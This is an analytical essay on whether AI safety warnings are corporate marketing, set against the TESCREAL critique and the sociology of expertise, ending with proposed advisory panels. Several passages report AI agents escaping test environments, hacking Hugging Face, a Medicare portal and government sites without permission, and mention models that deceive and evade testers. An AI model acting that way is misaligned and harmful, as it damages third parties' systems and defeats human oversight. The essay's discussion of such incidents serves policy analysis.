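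Part of this argument would be very hard to refute, because if warnings before a share sale show greed and warnings that accompany a delay are an excuse, no decision about the sale could count in the companies' favour. OpenAI delayed its sale, and Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic went ahead and began trading in November. A better test would be whether the warnings made a company lose anything it wanted to keep.

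In May, the University of Washington Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted a BBC article in which Bender called such warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She was therefore not responding to the September events or to the attack on Hugging Face, but her later comments to KIRO 7 show that the autumn did not change her priorities. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order added an example to her complaint about vocabulary, and the new term is AI hype because it describes even spreadsheet tools as superhuman.

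Writers with different politics had similar suspicions. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), the journalist Judd Legum called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence was making the industry more concentrated and less open.

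These writers use "regulatory capture", or the idea behind it, for two different things. Libertarians worry that a company will support strict rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Gebru mainly means that a company can persuade the government to accept its promises in place of strict rules. The accord is good evidence for her view, because the companies promised to monitor themselves and no regulator can punish them if they don't. However, the companies did not have to persuade Trump, who already opposed new rules, and Amodei was asking for a law.

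Gebru's remedy would cover some of the break-ins, since a company whose systems an AI agent damages could sue the developer for negligence without a new AI statute. Florida has gone further and asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. But America's main anti-hacking law mostly covers intentional break-ins, so it fits badly when no employee meant an agent to break in. Damages also depend on the harm done, and Amodei describes the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack as minimal. Paying small damages for a minor break-in gives a company worth more than $1 trillion little reason to prevent a more harmful one.

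### TESCREAL and its critics

Gebru's suspicion of the warnings is older than any of these share sales. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday*. They argued that a set of related ideologies drives the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system that can do most things people can. The acronym combines seven names, which Torres explained in an earlier discussion with Gebru, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*:

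- **Transhumanism** seeks to enhance human beings radically through technology.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement, most active in the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** expects AI to improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to colonising space and re-engineering the universe.
- **Rationalism** here means a community, much of it online, that tries to reason better.
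- **Effective altruism** uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.
- **Longtermism** gives great weight to the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism grew out of eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. Some of them asked why they should stop at perfecting humanity when they might surpass it. From the 1970s, genetic engineering and later technologies offered a way to do this within one generation. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards.

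They also trace the links between people. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose writing on existential risk was influential, took part in the extropian movement and helped found longtermism. His institute shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI in a 2007 book, also wrote a cosmist manifesto. Effective altruists' money also helped build the industry, with hundreds of millions of dollars going to Anthropic.

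In this account, "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want AI built as soon as possible, belong to the same movement. Both imagine people becoming digital and immortal and spreading through space, and they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to go wrong. Gebru and Torres concluded in 2024 that researchers should stop trying to build AGI, because nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. They recommended building systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test.

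Critics of the paper object that it relies on guilt by association. Huxley's politics have no bearing on whether an AI agent will escape human control. The eugenicists Francis Galton and Ronald Fisher also developed much of modern statistics, which researchers now use to detect racial bias. The history is more relevant to judging people's values. Torres found that several leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for disputed claims about race and intelligence. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. These facts are relevant to deciding whether to trust this community to say whose interests count.

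The other main objection is that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. The writer Ozy Brennan argued along these lines in *Asterisk* magazine in 2024, as did James Hughes and Eli Sennesh in a 2023 defence of left-wing transhumanism. Many effective altruists give money to malaria prevention and have no interest in becoming digital. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, while accelerationists want governments not to interfere. Gebru and Torres can reply that doomers and accelerationists share a vision of the future, but the two groups take opposite sides on whether to restrict AI, which is the question legislators have to decide.

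The theory is strongest on money and networks, because anyone can check who funded which company or which congressional fellow. But the theory fits badly with the claim that the warnings are marketing. If Amodei belongs to a movement that has feared superintelligent AI for decades, he probably means what he says. Gebru can consistently hold that company leaders believe their warnings and also profit from them, but then calling a warning "marketing" doesn't rebut it.

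David Karpf, a political scientist and critic of Silicon Valley, takes that position in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). He accepts that Coxon and his colleagues believe their warnings, but sees no reason why anyone else should. He thinks that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the rationalist community, and that their agreement therefore counts for little. This is a fair reason to discount agreement among friends, but a weaker reason to discount researchers who came to the worry from outside that community.

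### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who himself belongs to the rationalist community, replied to the critics on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He distinguishes three accusations: that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, to distract from present harms, or to have governments ban everyone except a few trusted firms. He calls all three "clearly false" and gives three arguments.

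His first point is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics not affiliated with a company. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. He also cites warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and names people who spoke out after leaving the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

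The survey doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander gives no comparable figure for company staff. The result also depends on the wording of the question. When Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the share who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer surveys about it, and many academics take money from technology companies. Hinton isn't a perfect outsider either, since he had worked at Google for ten years before he resigned to speak freely. But Alexander's argument doesn't need perfect independence, because a corporate plot can't easily explain why hundreds of academics with no shares to promote gave a worrying answer.

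Commercial interest can also encourage people to play the risk down. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Someone who dismisses Amodei because of his shares should treat LeCun the same way.

Alexander's second argument is that company leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not then work in technology, took part in a 62-page debate about superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped competing developers could learn to cooperate. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept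 asking how the company could raise more money and win. In 2026 Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI.

This is Alexander's best evidence. Amodei's 2026 plan closely resembles Hedley's, so he is unlikely to have invented it to sell Anthropic's shares. Gebru unintentionally supported the point in her November interview, when she recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried more about AI than about climate change. He told her that only AI could kill every human being, so his fear also predates 2026. But an early belief is weak evidence of why a company publicises it at a particular time, or of whether its policies match it. Anthropic held its founders' beliefs when it promised to halt if necessary, and still held them when it withdrew the promise.

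The third argument is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business strategy. The autumn's events provide a partial test. The table separates the two meanings of regulatory capture.

| Alleged motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Make products seem powerful | Anthropic sought a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of catastrophe | OpenAI paused training, held back a model and delayed its share sale |
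| Distract from present harms | Amodei's essay opens with loss of control, misuse and economic disruption, not discrimination or pollution | California passed laws on data centres and automated firing in the same month |
| Shut out rivals | A joint slowdown would protect the companies already ahead | Embedded evaluators would burden the leading companies most |
| Replace law with promises | The accord has no legal force | Amodei asked for legislation |

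Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of the company's motives, since companies must disclose serious risks before they sell shares, and investors can sue if they don't. A model that can hack anything might impress customers, but they probably wouldn't want one that hacks things without being asked. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is also unlikely to help sell its products.

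But the warnings don't seem to have been very bad for business. In the week it paused training, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He offered this as a reason companies could accept a slowdown, but it also shows why a sincere safety proposal might suit a company that is ahead. Alexander has shown that a deliberate plot is unlikely, but not that the companies' interests had no effect on their proposals.

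An official who accepts everything Gebru says about AI companies' incentives still has to find out whether their models are dangerous, and should get an assessment from someone who isn't selling them. Conversely, Amodei's sincerity is not evidence that his forecast of a botnet is right.

### What the break-ins change

The 2026 incidents make that second inspection easier because some of the evidence comes from outside evaluators and from the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

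| Target | What the agents did | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Attacked systems unrelated to their task | Small economic loss |
| Third parties, in four cases | Claude models reached the internet from tests and entered systems without permission | Not stated |
| Australian Medicare data portal | Breached the portal in June | Minor direct effects, according to the prime minister |
| US Department of Education | Found developer keys and used them to collect data | None found, and the data were already public |
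| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Reposted public information elsewhere on the internet | No private data taken |

The evaluator Transluce also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. The Medicare case shows why outside checks matter, because the Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

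Most of these incidents did little harm. They were also plainly failures of "faulty, unreliable systems", in Gebru's words. A company released or tested a product without adequate controls, and somebody else had to deal with the result. The critics could cite the break-ins as present harms to argue for liability. But they would have to give up the idea that all claims of dangerous ability are unsubstantiated, because agents that couldn't hack would have done no harm.

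The lawyer Matthew Butterick brought the first lawsuits against companies that trained generative AI on people's work without permission, and he has long complained that science fiction distorts policy. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he accepts that AI systems hacking their way out of their containers is plausible and already happening. He objects to the hypothetical next step in a *New York Times* article, in which such systems design an unstoppable virus, because it does nothing to suggest realistic policies.

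Amodei's argument also mixes evidence with prediction. The attack on Hugging Face is documented, but the claim that a later swarm could take over the internet is a forecast that depends on how fast abilities improve and whether developers fix the behaviour first. People can at least check that forecast when his 6 to 12 months end in September 2027, while predicting extinction requires much more extrapolation.

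The useful distinction is now between recorded events and predictions. A regulator can investigate an AI agent's entry into a government database just as it can investigate a wrongful arrest, and in both cases it can check how far predictions go beyond the recorded evidence. Anyone who prioritizes present harms because they are measurable should now want rules for AI agents too.

### Distrust of Anthropic

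On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They included Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the 2023 pause letter, and Steven Pinker, who had dismissed fears of a doomsday computer. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

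The Center for AI Safety had also organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. If fear of extinction were simply industry marketing, the leading campaigners on extinction risk would be unlikely to attack the company most associated with that fear just before its share sale.

Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously now make an argument very close to Gebru's. One is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a major donor to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. He objects to the position of Alexander (2026), who would prefer a global pause but argues in *Against SURA* that safety-minded companies should not stop alone while others continue. If no pause comes, Alexander argues, they should stay ahead and use their lead for safety research, releasing a superintelligent system only when a less careful rival is about to overtake them. In *Contra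 Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replies that this amounts to the same plan as the openly nationalist one for racing, which also begins with "we are the good guys". He distrusts the "good guys" for much the same reason as Gebru, although he takes the danger far more seriously.

Amodei (2026) set out his defence twelve days after the statement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that a careful company can pull its competitors towards better practices, and that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its lead to do so. Evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still thought a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

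Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the proposals but thought they fell well short. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, and then a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. An accelerationist who signed the statement would presumably oppose that even more strongly than Amodei does. Gebru wants companies to stop building general-purpose systems and to pay for the harm they cause. People in all these groups can agree that Anthropic should not judge its own safety, but they would advise a legislator very differently on who should judge it and what should happen next.

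## Whose expertise should inform AI policy

A government that doesn't want AI companies to judge their own products has to decide whom to ask instead. The critics of AI hype are well qualified to advise on biased hiring software, but much less qualified to advise on whether a model could break into a power company's network. Sociologists of expertise studied this problem long before chatbots existed. Their best-known cases involve officials who ignored people with relevant knowledge, but the sociologists have also found cases where the public should have had less say.

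### Contributing to a field and talking about it

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as designing an experiment. People with interactional expertise can discuss that work intelligently with those who do it, but can't do it themselves. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may learn to follow their arguments about a detector without being able to build one.

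Expertise of either kind comes from experience, so people without qualifications can have it. For the same reason, Collins and Evans give scientists no special authority outside their specialty. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. He knew far more about the software than about radiologists' daily work, and hospitals still need radiologists.

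Bender can contribute expertise in linguistics, and Gebru and Raji in testing systems for bias. They can follow a discussion of how a company protects its largest models from theft, but they aren't known for work on it. Amodei has trained large models but is a layman on employment discrimination.

Expertise also differs from having a stake in a decision. Collins and Evans imagine London financiers who buy hill farms as a weekend retreat and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers own the sheep and have a right to a say in what happens to them, but only the farmers know anything about sheep. The financiers could send a lawyer to represent their interests, but the farmers couldn't send anyone to use their skills for them.

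Sometimes the public should have less say in a technical judgement. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a nuclear waste flask in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told viewers that if this didn't convince them, nothing would. Specialists noticed that the organisers had removed the wagon's wheels and the track beyond the point of impact, either of which might have made the crash more damaging if left in place. A legislator who watches a company demonstrate its chatbot, or sees a critic's screenshot of a silly mistake, is in much the same position as those viewers.

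### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In May 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists said it would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and expected the ban to last three weeks.

The estimate had a reasonable basis. Lambs lose about half the caesium in their bodies every 12 days, so after three weeks on clean grass they would have only about 30% left. The scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium before it reached new grass, as clay does. But the hill soil is acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up again and the lambs kept eating it. After three weeks the government extended the ban indefinitely. The last British restrictions ended in 2012.

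In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne describes what the farmers knew. To test whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would help, the scientists spread it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition in an enclosure and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, though every farmer knew there was very little of it.

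The farmers were specialists in sheep, and they were right about sheep, so the case doesn't prove that ordinary people know better than scientists, as people often claim. The farmers did not spot the mistake about peat. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had spotted it, and that the government had ignored them too because its advisers thought like physicists. Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, which had covered up the extent of a reactor fire in 1957. Scientists insisted that it came from Chernobyl, and later admitted that only about half of it did. The farmers' distrust was partly justified, but they couldn't work out from their knowledge of sheep how much of the caesium came from each source.

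### The AIDS activists

The farmers could have improved official knowledge if anyone had listened, and American AIDS activists did improve it, as Epstein (1995) recounts in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*. In the 1980s, researchers wanted drug trials in which patients took no other medicines and some received a placebo. Dying patients had strong reasons to break these rules, and some shared their pills or had them analysed to find out whether they were real, which made the results less reliable than the researchers believed.

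The activists taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue the point, and won seats on the committees that planned government trials. Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients and to let them take other medicines. One of the strongest advocates was Martin Delaney of San Francisco. According to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, an earlier drug trial had cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. The organisers stopped that trial because of the side effects, but Delaney thought the cure justified the damage. He wanted patients to judge which risks were worth taking.

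Success also created a new division among the activists. Those who had learned the science were mostly educated white gay men, and Epstein describes tension between them and those who had not.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

People whom AI harms can often describe the harm in detail but not identify its cause, so they need researchers who can compare thousands of cases. A rejected job applicant, for example, sees only an email and may not know that software was involved. In this respect an auditor is more useful to a job applicant than a sociologist was to a sheep farmer, who saw his flock every day.

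Knowledge of language models also goes out of date faster than knowledge of hill sheep, in months rather than decades, as Bender and Koller's examples from GPT-2 did.

The farmers and patients drew on their own experience to correct scientists. Nobody has experienced an AI system permanently escaping human control, so nobody has full contributory expertise in it. Safety researchers know the most about how today's models deceive and evade their testers, but they too are extrapolating when they predict a catastrophe.

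Finally, the outsiders had some power because the scientists needed the farmers' land and the drug trials needed patients. A company can train a model on a novelist's books without her agreement or even her knowledge, so the critics depend much more on governments to be consulted.

### Five arguments for including the critics

The most common argument is that the critics know things model builders don't. It assumes that good rules depend on facts about language, measurement, labour and how people use a system, that builders usually lack this knowledge, and that the critics have it. Serena Oduro and Tamara Kneese defended the first of these assumptions in a 2024 policy brief for Data & Society, a research institute in New York. They called for "sociotechnical" expertise, meaning knowledge of a system together with the people and institutions around it, and wanted governments to hire social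 scientists as well as engineers. For example, an engineer can measure how accurately a program ranks job applicants, but somebody also has to find out whether recruiters read the applications or simply interview the top ten. Whether the critics have the relevant knowledge depends on the critic and the question, and an economist or an occupational psychologist may know more about hiring than any of the well-known critics.

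The case for independent advisers is a separate argument, because an independent adviser may know no more than a company's scientist. It assumes that companies gain from what regulators conclude, that the critics don't gain in the same way, and that regulators can't easily correct for the difference. Independence matters even to people who share the companies' fears. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), for example, recommends taking Anthropic's warning seriously but not letting it serve as cover for entrenching American AI companies. The critics have interests too, including grants, book sales and reputations for being critical. These give them less reason to favour a particular product, but some reason to find fault with all of them.

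The third argument is that the critics bring in people affected by AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the survey of 272 experts, reports that they thought developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the public were most vulnerable to them. This supports the argument's first premise, that the people with the power to act have weaker reasons to do so than the people most at risk. The argument also assumes that affected people are missing from policymaking and that inviting critics brings them in. Affected people often are missing, as the unions were from Bletchley, but inviting a professor doesn't include them.

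Disagreement can also expose errors. Suppose each member of a panel has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular flaw in a draft rule. If five members make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them overlook it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If they all trained in the same way and overlook the same things, the chance stays at 30%. The government's advisers on caesium were closer to the second case. The argument assumes that the critics' errors differ from other members' errors, and that someone is required to answer the critics' objections. The ecologists who said they had warned the government about peat disagreed with its advisers, but their disagreement had no effect.

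According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a January 2026 meeting on the risks of artificial general intelligence brought together two members of Congress and experts from national security, industry and research bodies, who "broadly agreed" that advanced AI could threaten economies and global stability. They may well be right, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if the guests had included several people likely to disagree.

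The last argument is that regulators should work closely with the critics because regulators have found their methods useful, and people who have devised useful methods are likely to devise more. The first premise is well supported. The Gender Shades audit came before an official test of racial bias in face matching, and the datasheets paper came before the EU's documentation rules. The second premise is plausible, but a regulator can use a published method without involving its inventor, as the US standards agency did. The critics are therefore most useful where no good test exists yet, for example for software that interviews job applicants by video.

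### Four objections to the critics

The most damaging objection is that the critics have misjudged what AI can do. The damage a model could do depends largely on its abilities. Someone who wrongly said that language models couldn't add, and who treated AI that does science as hype, is therefore a poor guide to whether a model could attack a hospital. Some on the left now make this objection too. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, a September article in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

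The critics can reply that being wrong about one thing doesn't make them wrong about another. The error rates in Gender Shades are correct whatever Buolamwini and Gebru think about machine understanding. The public and even the best forecasters also underestimated AI progress. But this reply is a good defence of the critics' advice on bias, labour and documentation, and a weak one of their advice on dangerous abilities. A government that wants to know what models will be able to do in two years should ask people whose earlier forecasts have proved accurate.

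Another objection is that some critics reject the technology outright. In August, Bender (2026) urged people to leave an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" and move towards firm resistance to AI. The AIDS activists wanted the trials to succeed because they needed the drugs. But an adviser who hopes a hiring tool never reaches the market has little reason to help write a test it could pass.

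But officials need to hear the case for not buying something, and suppliers won't make it. Bender's advice on leaving the middle ground is also more practical than her slogan. She recommends separating the technologies sold as AI, so that someone who works on one needn't defend the others. A panel could follow this advice by approving a transcription tool and rejecting software marketed as reading an applicant's personality from her face. The objection doesn't apply to Raji, who wants oversight that would make wide adoption safe. It counts against particular people, and mainly when a panel is deciding how to use a system rather than whether to use it.

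The critics' manner can also make it hard for others to serve on a panel with them. On their podcast, Bender and Hanna promise to pop AI hype "with the sharpest needles we can find", and the notes to one episode call people in AI safety grifters. A safety researcher may reasonably not want to spend a year on a committee with someone who has called him that. Bender dismisses complaints that strong statements turn people away as "tone policing", and thinks they really mean that the listener feels uncomfortable. That is sometimes true, but discomfort also makes people stop answering emails, and panel members need to work together.

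The AIDS activists were at least as abrasive. Their best-known group, ACT UP, besieged the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and occupied part of the National Institutes of Health in 1990. Some of its members later planned trials with the scientists they had shouted at, helped by the fact that both sides wanted a treatment. Critics and safety researchers also share some aims, such as outside audits, and not every critic wants a fight. The journalist Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, flatly denies that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks the fear may help the movement against large technology companies. A chair can reasonably choose members who have already worked with opponents.

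A harder objection to answer is that a few prominent academics do not represent warehouse workers, data labellers or people whom police have wrongly arrested. Nobody elected these academics, and the people they speak for can't replace them. A panel that wants to hear affected people's interests should invite someone accountable to them, such as a union officer, or a data labeller if it wants to hear about their experience.

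Direct experience has limits too. Collins and Evans point out that people who live near a proposed quarry know exactly how it would spoil the area, but may know little about its benefits for the wider region. Similarly, residents near a data centre can tell a planning committee about noise and wells, but someone else has to estimate what the region would gain.

### Who decides which risks come first?

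The remaining objection is that the right to be heard does not include the right to set priorities. "Present harms first" is partly a judgement about whom the state should help. A linguist's opinion on that should count for no more than anyone else's, and it would be odd for a democracy to let an expert panel settle it.

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published a short article in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?". They argued that technical work on making models safe could not be enough, because a model that does exactly what its developer wants may still harm people if the developer wants the wrong thing. They concluded that no group of experts, and especially not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and which values a safe system should follow. They did not exempt critics of technology companies, but the critics of AI hype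 can accept this limit because it applies equally to everyone else.

Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, made a related objection to Collins and Evans. She argued that before anyone can choose the right technical experts, someone has to make the political decision that the issue is technical. If a ministry asks only how accurate face recognition is, it has already decided not to ask whether police should track people at demonstrations.

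AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin, applies this criticism to narratives about the distant future. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus of policy. They argue that longtermists treat superintelligent AI as inevitable, though governments could choose not to allow it, and present guesses as measured probabilities. They add that longtermist arguments seem neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but give little weight to rights and dignity, which are hard to quantify.

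They worry about calculations like this one. Suppose a policy reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million, and ten trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. By this calculation, the policy saves ten million lives on average, more than almost any programme for people alive today. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so the result comes from multiplying an enormous number by an invented one.

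Loi and colleagues are right to distrust this calculation as a way to set budgets, but the worry about extinction doesn't depend on it. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the same policy would save 8,000 lives on average, which is worth some money but doesn't override everything else. Someone who puts the risk at several per cent has reason to be alarmed without considering future generations. Loi and colleagues also go too far in saying that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermist frameworks dominate. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, had signed AI Now's brief on general-purpose AI a few weeks earlier.

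The critics' complaint about false precision also applies to estimates they might like. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts gave environmental harm and inequality a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, even with practical safeguards. They said the same of cyberattacks and dangerous abilities. These figures are personal judgements. They show that experts take both kinds of risk seriously, but a finance minister can't work out from them how to divide the money.

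AlgorithmWatch prefers to start with people's rights and evidence from particular places. It builds tools to assess how systems affect fundamental rights, and it found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation did not properly protect regional candidates in Germany. This approach is good for finding present harms, but it would probably not have found an agent trying to leave a test environment, which is a reason to fund both kinds of work.

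### The search for a reliable narrator

In October 2026 Josh Marshall, the journalist who founded the American news site Talking Points Memo, tried to work out whom to believe about the risk of extinction from AI. In his article for the site, *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (2026), he described rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as a single "nexus", present both among the people building AI and among those warning about it.

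A friend replied to Marshall that odd people can still be right, and sent him a report from RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US government. Marshall liked its recommendations that developers show new systems to be safe before building or releasing them, and that public institutions take part in the decisions. But he wrote in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* that the report's notes led "overwhelmingly" to Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and institutes close to them. He didn't trust these writers' values or reasoning, and he didn't know who the reliable narrators were.

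His complaint doesn't refute the report. For years few other people wrote about existential risk, so anyone who surveyed the subject had to cite them. Marshall himself thought the recommendations were sensible, whoever had inspired them. But he had noticed a real problem. A reader may count several reports as independent when they all rely on the same few authors.

The problem goes beyond RAND's notes. In a September survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, most of the national security experts who responded put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. They included former under secretaries and retired senior officers, so they were hardly a group of rationalists. But the Future of Life Institute supported the survey, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*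 (2026). That support doesn't make the answers false, but a careful reader would want to see how the questions were worded. The critics have the same problem, since many of them have shared employers and funders.

Relying on sceptics doesn't solve the problem either. In September Marshall had recommended Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, as "highly respected", according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. Marcus is worth reading, but he also has a position to defend.

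Collins and Evans use "discrimination" for the way people without technical knowledge judge experts, by asking whether a speaker has been unreliable before, whether her claims are consistent, and whether they are suspiciously convenient for her. Marshall did this when he read the notes. Discrimination is a good way to decide whom to doubt, but it can't establish whether a claim is true.

An official can do better by looking for claims that can be checked without trusting the person who makes them. For example, a website's operator can check its own logs for a break-in, and forecasts can be scored once their dates have passed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that puts the same questions about catastrophes, cybercrime and smaller incidents to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Officials will eventually be able to see which group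 was closest on cybercrime. A question about the death of a tenth of humanity won't help them compare the groups in the same way, but a person's good record on the smaller questions is some reason to listen to them on the larger one.

### Two panels of ten

Suppose a government is drafting two rules on AI and wants ten advisers for each. The first, on hiring, would require suppliers to test their software for unequal results and would allow rejected applicants to appeal. The second, on model security, would require developers to protect their most capable models from theft and to keep AI agents from leaving test environments.

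For the hiring rule, the panel has to decide what counts as an unequal result. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the software recommends 150 of the men (25%) and 72 of the women (18%). The women's rate is then 72% of the men's, and American regulators have long treated a figure below 80% as a warning sign. An auditor who knows statistics can say whether the gap might be due to chance. An occupational psychologist can say whether the software measures anything that matters for the job, and a lawyer can say what defence the employer would have. If only three applicants are deaf, percentages won't show whether they were treated unfairly, and someone from a disability organisation is more likely to know what goes wrong.

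The panel also needs people who know how employers behave. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. The law let employers decide whether their software influenced decisions enough to be covered. An investigator who had enforced employment law might have warned the city council about that.

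The security rule raises other questions. How would a foreign intelligence service steal a model, and could it do so by recruiting an employee? Which records would show that an agent was trying to escape? How soon must a developer warn an organisation that the developer's agent has entered its systems?

| Kind of member | Hiring rule | Model-security rule |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers | Two auditors of hiring software | Two evaluators who test agents for hacking and escape |
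| Builders | One engineer from a supplier | Two engineers from competing developers |
| Users | One recruiter | None |
| Specialists | An occupational psychologist and a linguist | Three security experts, on networks, employees and data centres |
| People affected | A union officer and someone from a disability organisation | Someone who dealt with an agent's break-in |
| Law and enforcement | A discrimination lawyer and an investigator | An incident investigator |
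| Other researchers | None | An academic who studies models from outside |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Well-known critics could fill three of the hiring seats. Raji would be a strong choice for one of the two auditor seats, and Buolamwini could take the other. Bender or another linguist would be useful because software that scores interviews may mark people down for their dialect. A specialist in existential risk would have little to add on hiring.

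The critics have a good claim to the academic's seat on the security panel, because security rules can easily stop outsiders from examining models for bias, and a panel of security experts might not notice. Hugging Face could provide the member who dealt with a break-in, but the engineer who handled the attack would be a better choice than Mitchell, its chief ethics scientist. The two evaluators should be people who have tested agents, whatever they think about extinction, so a philosopher who has spent 20 years worrying about superintelligence has no better claim to those seats than Bender does.

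The security panel has more company engineers because companies know things about their own systems that nobody else does. These engineers should come from competing developers, so they can contradict one another, and should take no part in recommending penalties. Every member of both panels should declare their employers and funders, and the government should publish dissenting opinions with its reply to each.

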